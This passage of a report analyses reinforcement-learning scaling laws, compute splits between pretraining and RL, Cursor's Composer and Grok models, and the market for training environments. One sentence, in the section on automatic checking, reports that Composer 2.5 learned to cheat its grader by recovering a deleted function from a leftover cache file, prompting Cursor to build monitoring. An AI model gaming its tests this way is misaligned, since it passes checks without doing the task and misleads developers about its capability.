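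The researchers began with small comparisons of single design choices, at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and moved on to runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL. A curve fitted to the first half of this run closely predicted the second half. The same method worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model with 17 billion active parameters. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run remained accurate up to 45,000.

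The long run used less than a quarter of the study's compute. Finding a recipe whose results the team could forecast therefore took about three times as much compute as the run, though a developer could reuse the recipe.

### The curve and a worked example

The law is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
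- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but does not pass while the model and data stay the same.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the long run, Khatri and colleagues estimated A at 0.645, B at 1.70 and C_mid at 10,909 GPU-hours. The table uses these values and an illustrative starting pass rate of 30%. At 50,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.218, and raising that to the power 1.70 gives 0.075. The possible gain is 34.5 points (64.5 − 30). Dividing it by 1 + 0.075 gives 32.1 points, for a pass rate of 62.1%.

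| GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Pass rate | Points added by the last doubling | GPU-hours per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 12,500 | 56% | 49.2% | 9.6 | 650 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% | 8.5 | 1,500 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% | 4.4 | 5,700 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.7% | 1.6 | 31,000 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64.3% | 0.5 | 190,000 |
| 400,000 | 99.8% | 64.4% | 0.2 | 1,200,000 |

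Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of about 3.2 and costs twice as much as the previous doubling, so each doubling multiplies the cost per added point by about 6.5. A run 100 times larger, at 10 million GPU-hours, would add less than one point. A planner who trusted this curve would pay for that run only after changing the model, the data or the recipe.

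The table also shows that the headline forecast was easier than it sounds. The model had already made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway mark, so the second half added only 1.6 points. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceilings varied enough that they adopted a two-point error margin.

Predicting that the curve would flatten was still an achievement. A power law fitted to the same half of the run gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The study is good evidence that a developer can tell when a run is close to its ceiling, but weaker evidence that a developer can forecast the steep part of the curve, where most of the gain comes from.

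### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

For a planner, the study's most useful idea is that some choices change the ceiling, A, while others change only B and C_mid. A developer can make up for a slow recipe by buying more chips, but Khatri and colleagues warn in the slides for their 2026 conference talk that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

Reducing a rounding mismatch produced one of the largest changes to the ceiling. The software that generates rollouts and the software that learns from them round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities, so the mismatch distorts its updates. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that extra chips could not have produced with the old rounding.

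Changing the rule that limits how far one training step can push the model raised the ceiling by a large margin. Under the baseline rule, from a variant of GRPO called DAPO, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen too far. Wolfe explains that this can exclude rare but important words, such as "wait" when a model begins to reconsider its answer. The new rule, called CISPO, keeps those tokens in the update but caps their influence.

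Other changes raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Raising the rollout limit from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 increased the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but moved the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Assuming the table's starting pass rate, the longer setting overtakes the shorter one only after about 35,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory that compared raw scores at 10,000 GPU-hours would have picked the shorter setting, despite its lower ceiling. Model size had the strongest effect. Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

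By contrast, the way the software averages its corrections across rollouts and the way it rescales scores mainly affected speed.

The division between the two groups is not firm. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved. Removing even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped Scout. The ceiling therefore seems to depend on the whole combination, so a developer cannot predict what a new recipe will achieve by adding up the gains from separate experiments.

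### What the law leaves out

ScaleRL's main model was small and trained repeatedly on one problem set. If the long run's batch size of 2,048 counts rollouts, as the smaller batch sizes in the study do, the run covered the set about 18 times. The law describes a fixed model with fixed data, so it cannot be used to predict how far the ceiling would rise if the developer bought more or harder problems. Khatri and colleagues leave that question to future work.

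Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a budget between problems per batch, rollouts per problem and training steps. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, 512 remained the best choice even when they tried 2,048. They argue that this is to be expected when the model and problem set stay the same, much as a larger model stops helping in ordinary machine learning unless it also gets more data.

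The 1,000 held-back test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose with compute, but the researchers did not fit their scaling law to those scores. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising. An accurate forecast of the pass rate can therefore still be wrong about the improvement customers would notice.

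There is some evidence that the method works for more than one subject at a time. A run on mathematics and code together produced a predictable curve for each subject. The mathematics ceiling was 0.595, within the error margin of the 0.610 from a run on mathematics alone.

### From half a billion to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more thoroughly. They trained the Qwen2.5 family, whose seven models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share one design, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law predicts L, the share of test problems the model gets wrong:

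log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of parameters, C is RL compute in FLOP, and E(N) sets the height of each model's line. The learning efficiency k(N) measures how quickly errors fall as compute grows. It rises with model size but levels off towards K_max. For the base models, K_max is about 0.135 and N₀ about 13 billion parameters. With these values, a tenfold increase in RL compute cuts the error rate by 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 20% for one with 32 billion and 23% for one with 72 billion. For an infinitely large model, the cut would be only 27%.

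Tan and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and closely predicted the efficiency of the largest one. This helps a planner judge whether a bigger model will respond well to RL before paying to train it.

Forecasting a much longer run is riskier. After training, the 72-billion-parameter base model solved about 61% of the test problems. If the law held for another hundredfold increase in compute, it would solve 77%. But this formula has no accuracy limit below 100%. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer a second formula with a minimum error rate for each model. It also fits their results well, and it leaves less to gain from a long run. The runs were also small, using around 10²⁰ FLOP for the largest models. Even a hundred times that would be about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL.

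The study does ease one worry about ScaleRL, the repeated use of the same problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed total amount of training, using each problem 25 times gave almost the same result as using only fresh problems. At 100 times, the model clearly began to overfit, learning the particular problems at the expense of performance on new ones. If this carries over to larger runs, a developer that had used each problem once would need at least four times as many problems for a run 100 times longer, to keep each one to 25 uses.

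### Straight lines in 2026

Several studies in 2026 replaced the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's slopes for OpenAI's models describe this kind of log-linear growth. Meta's own *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) shows that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, as did its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set improved smoothly.

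The post presents these results as evidence that Meta's approach scales predictably, and lists the company's Hyperion data centre among the investments that will support further scaling. The results are weak evidence for a planner because the charts measure RL in steps, and a step can require more compute as rollouts get longer. The straight line also shows performance only on tasks the model was training on.

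A straight line and an S-curve can both describe the same data over a short range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the line as an approximation to the steep middle of the S-curve, and uses it because most of the study's runs were too short to show the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two were almost indistinguishable within the fitted range, and that in mathematics both extrapolated reliably to about twice the compute used in the fit.

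The gap between a straight-line forecast and the curve grows with compute. In the ScaleRL example, the curve at 12,500 GPU-hours is rising by 33 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A planner who extended that trend in a straight line would expect a pass rate of 79% at 100,000 GPU-hours, where the curve gives 64%. With a hundredfold increase from 12,500 GPU-hours, the line would reach an impossible 116%.

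ScaleRL's curve rises from 10% to 90% of the possible gain while compute grows only about 13-fold. In OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3, performance rose fairly steadily over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's changes to its data and methods may explain the difference, if each new recipe began to improve results as the previous one levelled off. Over a wide range of compute, a series of S-curves can look like a straight line, and a planner who extends that line is assuming that researchers will keep finding better recipes.

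### A forecast tested at 100 times the compute

The most demanding test of an RL forecast used small game-playing agents rather than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained these agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They fitted their scaling laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then checked the predictions at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest run they fitted.

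The average game score was a poor basis for prediction because points do not rise evenly with skill. The researchers therefore used a version of Elo, the chess rating system. They had every pair of agents play the same set of levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results. With each tenfold increase in compute, the rating rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

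| Game | Compute, relative to largest fitted run | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the compute, both forecasts were about 80 points too high, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in one agent's win rate against another. That is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation. The Craftax run also set a record for the game, scoring 54.0% of the maximum, up from the previous best of 20.6%.

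The last step in Craftax is less reassuring, because the rating rose by only 98 points between 10 and 100 times the compute, less than half of what the law predicted for a tenfold increase. One step is too little evidence to show that progress was levelling off, but an investor would want to know whether it was before paying for another tenfold increase. The rating also only compares agents with each other, and doesn't measure whether the better one can do a job that someone will pay for.

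Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every environment. At one point in Craftax, a smaller model overtook a larger one as the budget grew. They suspect that the agents were giving up fighting to learn a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon. The smaller model could practise more for the same compute, and the larger one did not yet benefit from its extra capacity. A planner whose small test runs all fell on one side of such a change could choose the wrong model size.

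### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

All of these laws take the pretrained model as given, but a developer planning a new model has to pay for both stages. Testing many combinations would be too expensive with large language models, so Shen and colleagues used chess in July 2026. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The team compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and arrived at a joint law:

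R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, and C_RL is the RL compute. L_pt is the model's loss after pretraining, and f converts this loss to the expected score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The slope g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

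In this law, pretraining therefore both raises the score at any given amount of RL and makes further RL more productive. The ranking of models by pretraining loss matched their ranking after RL almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 at the highest RL compute. For a developer, a poor pretraining run would then be a warning of poor RL results.

Shen and colleagues then used the law to search for the best way to divide a compute budget. RL's best share rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The larger model's total budget is about 200 times the smaller's, since compute grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of text grows in proportion. A planner who trusted the trend would raise RL's share by about seven percentage points for a run 100 times larger, while increasing the compute for both stages.

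These shares are close to the 25% implied by Ord's slopes in the earlier calculation, and well below the half or more implied by Epoch AI's. The agreement with Ord may be a coincidence, because the chess models were tiny and the chess law has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues found that the law broke down on easy puzzles once strong models could solve most of them. They also took a language model with 1 billion parameters at 14 stages of pretraining and trained each version on mathematics with RL. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a better result after RL, and more pretraining made RL more productive. This supports the form of the law outside chess, but does not establish the best division between pretraining and RL for language models.

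The shares also measure FLOPs rather than spending. If RL costs two to three times as much per FLOP, as estimated earlier, a 28% share of FLOPs would come to about 44–54% of the chip bill.

The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on how customers will use the model. When Shen and colleagues gave the models 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Customers who can easily check answers, and so can let the model try many times, may therefore gain less from RL than those who need the first answer to be right.

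## Cursor's Composer: more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining

Cursor sells a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. It began by selling access to other companies' models and released its own, Composer 1, in October 2025. The programmer Willison noted at the time that Cursor had designed the model for speed and used RL to specialise it for software engineering. Cursor has since published some of the compute proportions that larger laboratories keep secret, so Composer is a rare public example of how a company scales RL for a single field.

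### Twenty times more RL on the same model

Composer 1.5 followed in early 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If RL made up nearly all of that post-training, Composer 1's RL must have used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the Composer models with each other and with general models. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks. Cursor built Composer 2 on the model Kimi K2.5. All scores are percentages.

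| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

From Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, the scores rose by 6 to 9 points. RL compute rose twentyfold, or about 1.3 factors of ten, so each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of about 5 to 7 points, compared with about 15 for OpenAI's o1 and o3 on AIME. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and software work may be harder to improve than competition mathematics. But even 5 to 7 points may overstate the effect of the extra RL compute. Composer 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, which Cursor calls critical to the model's intelligence, so part of the gain probably came from longer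 answers.

Cursor concluded that it could keep scaling RL for coding "with predictable intelligence improvements". Two models are too few for an outsider to check that, and Cursor used a different base model for the next one.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. It is built on Kimi K2.5, a general model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor chose it after testing candidates' knowledge of code and ability to track a program's state, and considering how fast it could serve them.

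Cursor first continued the pretraining on a mix of data that was mostly code. It spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000 tokens and on worked examples of coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped the later RL, the researchers ran a separate experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave three copies different amounts of further pretraining, then trained each briefly on the same examples and gave each an identical RL run. The copies with lower prediction error earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

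Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess and mathematics. Cursor's experiment covers only three versions of one small model, but it extends the finding to coding agents. The extra pretraining was specialised, so some of the knowledge that makes RL productive can come from a company's own field.

For the RL stage, Cursor copied its product as closely as it could. Each rollout ran in its own virtual machine, with a codebase and the tools that customers' agents use. A duplicate of Cursor's servers handled functions such as code search. The model never trained on the same task twice. The algorithm resembled GRPO but did not divide scores by the group's standard deviation. When every rollout in a group is correct, their scores differ only trivially, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would turn those differences into large updates.

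Long jobs can involve more text than the model can take in at once, so Composer 2 learned to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Because the final score applied to the summaries as well as the work, RL discouraged summaries that lost important details.

Cursor also used RL to limit the cost of each answer. It subtracted a penalty from the reward:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

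Here x is the model's effort, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add the same penalty as the 11 units between 24 and 35. The penalty therefore encourages the model to finish easy jobs quickly without strongly discouraging long work on hard ones. A developer can use such a penalty to limit RL's tendency to lengthen answers.

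Some researchers argue that RL mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the model's average score should rise during training while its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts stays flat. Both rose during Composer 2's training. Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions (*A technical report on Composer 2*). In chess, by contrast, RL added little for larger models given 16 attempts at each puzzle.

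Cursor's training job used GPUs in three regions, and the company Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each update to the trillion-parameter model was only a few gigabytes because Cursor sent just the changes. This is good evidence that a developer can spread RL across rented sites instead of using one giant campus.

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it led by 9 points when Kimi ran in Cursor's software, but by less than one point over the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi. The largest gain came on CursorBench, the test that most resembles Cursor's training tasks, and Cursor designed both the test and the training. Even so, CursorBench may well be a better guide to customers' work than public tests are, because its tasks require a median of 181 changed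 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench sets that Cursor examined.

### Composer 2.5 and the 85% figure

Composer 2.5, released in mid-2026, uses the same Kimi K2.5 base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had.

One of the new methods corrects the model at particular steps, in addition to scoring the whole rollout. The score alone gives little information about a single mistake, because a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and one mistaken tool call in the middle hardly affects the result. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint.

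According to a Cursor chart described in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Moonshot's pretraining of Kimi K2 and K2.5 took about 7.5% of the total compute each, and Cursor's own training took the other 85%. That 85% includes further pretraining as well as RL, so RL's share is smaller by an unknown amount. RL used more compute than all the pretraining combined only if Cursor's further pretraining took less than 35% of the total.

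| Date | Model | Compute relative to the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL: 3.75% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL: about 100%, from xAI's chart |
| October 2025 | Composer 1 | RL: at least about 5%, inferred from Composer 1.5 |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | All post-training: more than 100% |
| Mid-2026 | Composer 2.5 | Further pretraining and RL: about 570% |

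The series shows how far some developers have gone, not an industry-wide trend. According to Kourabi and Patel, Alibaba was still near R1-Zero's level in January 2026. A high ratio of RL to pretraining compute also does not necessarily mean a large budget, because the ratio rises when the base model took little compute to pretrain as well as when RL uses a lot.

A developer that pays for both pretraining and RL also can't use the 85% figure to decide how to divide its money. Moonshot had already paid for Kimi's pretraining, so all of Cursor's training money had to go to later stages. Cursor's split between further pretraining and RL would be more informative, but the company has not published it.

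### What programming contributes

On one reading, Composer shows that focused RL is profitable in a field with many customers and work that a computer can check. Cursor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in February 2026, having doubled in three months. But Cursor reached that figure before it released Composer 2, and it was also selling access to other companies' models, so the revenue is stronger evidence of demand for coding agents than of a return on Cursor's RL.

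Prices are more direct evidence. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A faster version costs $3 and $15. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the model's results on the Coding Agent Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from three coding tests. Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at very high reasoning settings. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast version and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, higher than Opus 4.7 (61.6%) and GPT-5.5 (59.2%) at their default settings but lower than their best scores (64.8% and 64.3%).

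A customer who can accept a slightly weaker model therefore saves about nine-tenths of the price. Cursor may be charging too little to recover what it spent on training, so its prices don't necessarily reflect its costs. Still, an independent test found that a specialized model came close to the leading general models of the time for far less money, which supports the claim that a narrow use can be served with less compute.

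Automatic checking made much of the training possible. For some of Composer 2.5's tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, the model had to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests graded the result. Such checks cost much less than laboratory experiments but still require a lot of computing infrastructure. Cursor's system, for example, manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster. The model also learned to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and Cursor had to build monitoring tools to catch this. Tests cannot score everything customers want, so Composer 2's rewards also covered coding style and communication.

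Cursor could also model its training tasks on real requests, because its product already recorded how developers and agents work together. A newcomer to a different trade might not have such records.

### What the borrowed base model contributes

The other reading is that Cursor's success depended on a general model that someone else had paid to train. Measured in compute alone, that contribution looks small. If Kimi's pretraining made up 15% of Composer 2.5's total training compute, Cursor could have covered it by increasing its own training compute by 18%. For R1-Zero, by contrast, pretraining was about 96% of the total.

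However, developing a base model takes more compute than the final training run alone. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 12–23% of research compute at two other Chinese companies. If the same was true at Moonshot, pretraining worth 15 units would imply about 65 to 125 units of research compute, compared with 85 for Cursor's own training of the model. Some of Moonshot's research compute would have gone to other models, so this overstates how much Cursor saved by using its base model. Even so, a company that had to develop its own base model might have needed about twice as much compute as Cursor used.

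The base model's quality probably mattered more than its cost. Composer 2 beat Composer 1.5 by 17 points on CursorBench. At the rate of improvement between the first two models, about 4.8 points per tenfold increase in RL, Composer 1.5 would have needed roughly 4,000 times more RL to match Composer 2. Cursor reached that score within months by starting again from a downloadable model.

That comparison is rough because Composer 2 also had further pretraining, new tasks and better methods. Kimi K2.5 alone doesn't explain the result, since it scored lower on CursorBench than Composer 1. Most likely, the new base made Cursor's training more productive, as the Qwen experiment would suggest. Cursor's decision shows that more RL had become less worthwhile than a better base model, but not that RL had reached a ceiling. Cursor never published a curve showing that RL on the old base had stopped working.

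### A larger model trained from scratch

Once Cursor had access to more chips, it chose to spend compute on pretraining. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said the two were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* put the increase at ten to twenty times and reported that the model would also handle tasks other than coding.

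Grok 4.5, which the companies released in July 2026, appears to be that model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the company deliberately used broader data than for Composer 2.5, including scientific problems, research papers and office work. This was a change of direction, because a Cursor researcher had argued in a podcast episode accompanying Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model has limited capacity and should devote all of it to software engineering.

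Cursor may have broadened the training data to sell to more kinds of customer, and it has not shown that the breadth made the model better at coding. CursorBench cannot settle the question, because Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data and left the test out of the launch results. The company has not abandoned Composer, its cheaper specialist model. Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Cursor promised more models of Composer's size. Customers were still using Composer 2.5 in November, according to a service notice on outages.live's *Cursor* (2026).

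Later versions combined more RL with more pretraining or a larger base. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits a longer run of supplemental training with giving "a stronger foundation" for the RL that followed. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, had a larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks, many of which take hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives these scores on a new version of CursorBench:

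| Model | CursorBench 4.0 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 40.4% | $2 / $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | $4 / $20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 46.3% | $2 / $6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.8% | $10 / $50 |

Grok 4.7 ran at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6, so training does not account for the whole 5.9-point difference. The base model and the RL training changed together, so nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. The strongest general model still led on Cursor's own test, but it costs five times as much as Grok 4.7 for input and more than eight times as much for output.

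SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports a price of $60 billion. That price covers Cursor's customers and data as well as its models, so it doesn't measure what the RL was worth. Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's GPUs as a main benefit of the deal, saying they would allow stronger models that are cheaper to run. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google. Cursor had built a competitive specialist model with rented chips and a free base model, but its next generation drew on a data centre buildout meant for general AI.

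## Buying training tasks: the market for reinforcement learning environments

Developers that lack records like Cursor's pay others to write training tasks and build the software the model practises in. The tasks and software cost much less than chips, but they matter to chip buyers because extra compute adds little once a model nears its ceiling on a fixed set of problems.

### From instruction to score

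A typical programming task starts with a bug that somebody has already fixed. Kourabi and Patel describe how such fixes become exercises in SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks. Its developers take a past change to a program that solved a reported problem and also added or altered tests. They restore the code to its earlier state and check that at least one test fails. In training, the model receives a description of the problem and a copy of the old code, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it ends its attempt. The grader then runs the tests, and the rollout counts as a success if the failing tests now pass and no others have broken.

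An office task also needs an imitation of the office software. In an example from Barber and Denain, the model works in a copy of Excel that holds raw sales data and is instructed to make a pivot table that summarizes revenue by region. The model clicks and types, and after each action it receives the new state of the spreadsheet. At the end, the grader compares the table with a reference solution. The same copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one.

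Much office work has no single correct output. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a test by Halluminate, a supplier specialising in finance, in which a model must revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. Because the terms change, the model must find the latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across 88 tasks of this kind. To score open-ended work, developers often have experts write a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, and have a second model mark each rollout against it.

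### Prices and suppliers

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though an especially complex software task can occasionally cost $20,000. The replica software used for the tasks costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put a website replica at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the website replica adds about $67 per task and the product replica about $1,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a shared licence.

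Chinese developers pay similar amounts for records of people at work, a related product. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan for a complete work process.

The best-known figure for total spending comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year (cited in Barber and Denain). This was a budget under discussion for a single year, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic actually spent or whether it spends that much every year.

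Suppliers' revenues are better evidence of the size of the market, although they usually include other kinds of training data. Mercor, which recruits experts to write tasks and rubrics, had $614 million of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information. Its revenue grew fast enough that June's total, annualized, was $2 billion. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds the replica applications, in July and raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November. Scale AI said in February that nearly half of its new data projects involved RL environments.

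The market also includes many small firms. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Halluminate has nine employees, and its chief executive told Shao that it earns tens of millions of dollars a year and sells to four of the five leading American developers of closed models. Investors have bid up such companies quickly. AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

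None of this is independent evidence that AI earns money from ordinary businesses. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from model developers, so its growth depends on the same investment boom as the data centres. Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to more start-ups and large companies.

Foreign demand for environments is also hard to separate from demand for other training data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, but no source gives the share spent on environments.

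### How much a task is worth

In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, one participant suggested that a developer could reasonably spend the same order of magnitude on building a task as on the compute to train with it. A long rollout on a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1, and a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them, which would put the compute at $10 to $1,000 per task.

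Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells environments, get a higher figure. They assume that each rollout uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50, and that each task gets 64 rollouts. Each training run then costs $480 per task, or $2,400 in total if the developer uses the task five times in research and production.

The table applies both estimates to a task that costs $1,000 to build. The middle row uses round numbers within the LessWrong ranges, and every row assumes the rollouts are for one training run.

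| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts per run | Compute, one run | Compute, five runs | Task's share of total cost, one run | Task's share, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, low | $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $50 | 99% | 95% |
| LessWrong, middle | $0.30 | 300 | $90 | $450 | 92% | 69% |
| LessWrong, high | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 50% | 17% |
| Mechanize | $7.50 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 | 68% | 29% |

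Reuse makes an expensive task easier to justify, because the developer pays for the task once but for compute on every run. On the middle estimate, a $1,000 task costs eleven times as much as the compute spent on it in one run, but only about twice as much as the compute spent on it over five runs.

Tasks become too easy as models improve, which limits how often a developer can reuse them. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that the company's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. A developer might therefore use a task five times in experiments over a few months, but not once in each of five successive generations of models.

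The two estimates differ mainly in the cost of a rollout. Mechanize uses the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, reasoning that xAI could have sold the same computing time. The LessWrong participant replied that customers may pay three times what the compute costs the developer, and that many training tasks are much shorter than 500,000 tokens. If both points are right and the average rollout uses 100,000 tokens at $5 per million, it costs $0.50.

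The 30-billion-parameter example at the start of the report supports the lower range. A 20,000-token rollout there costs one to eight cents, so one of 500,000 tokens would cost about 25 cents to $2, not counting the extra computation that long texts require. The largest models would cost more.

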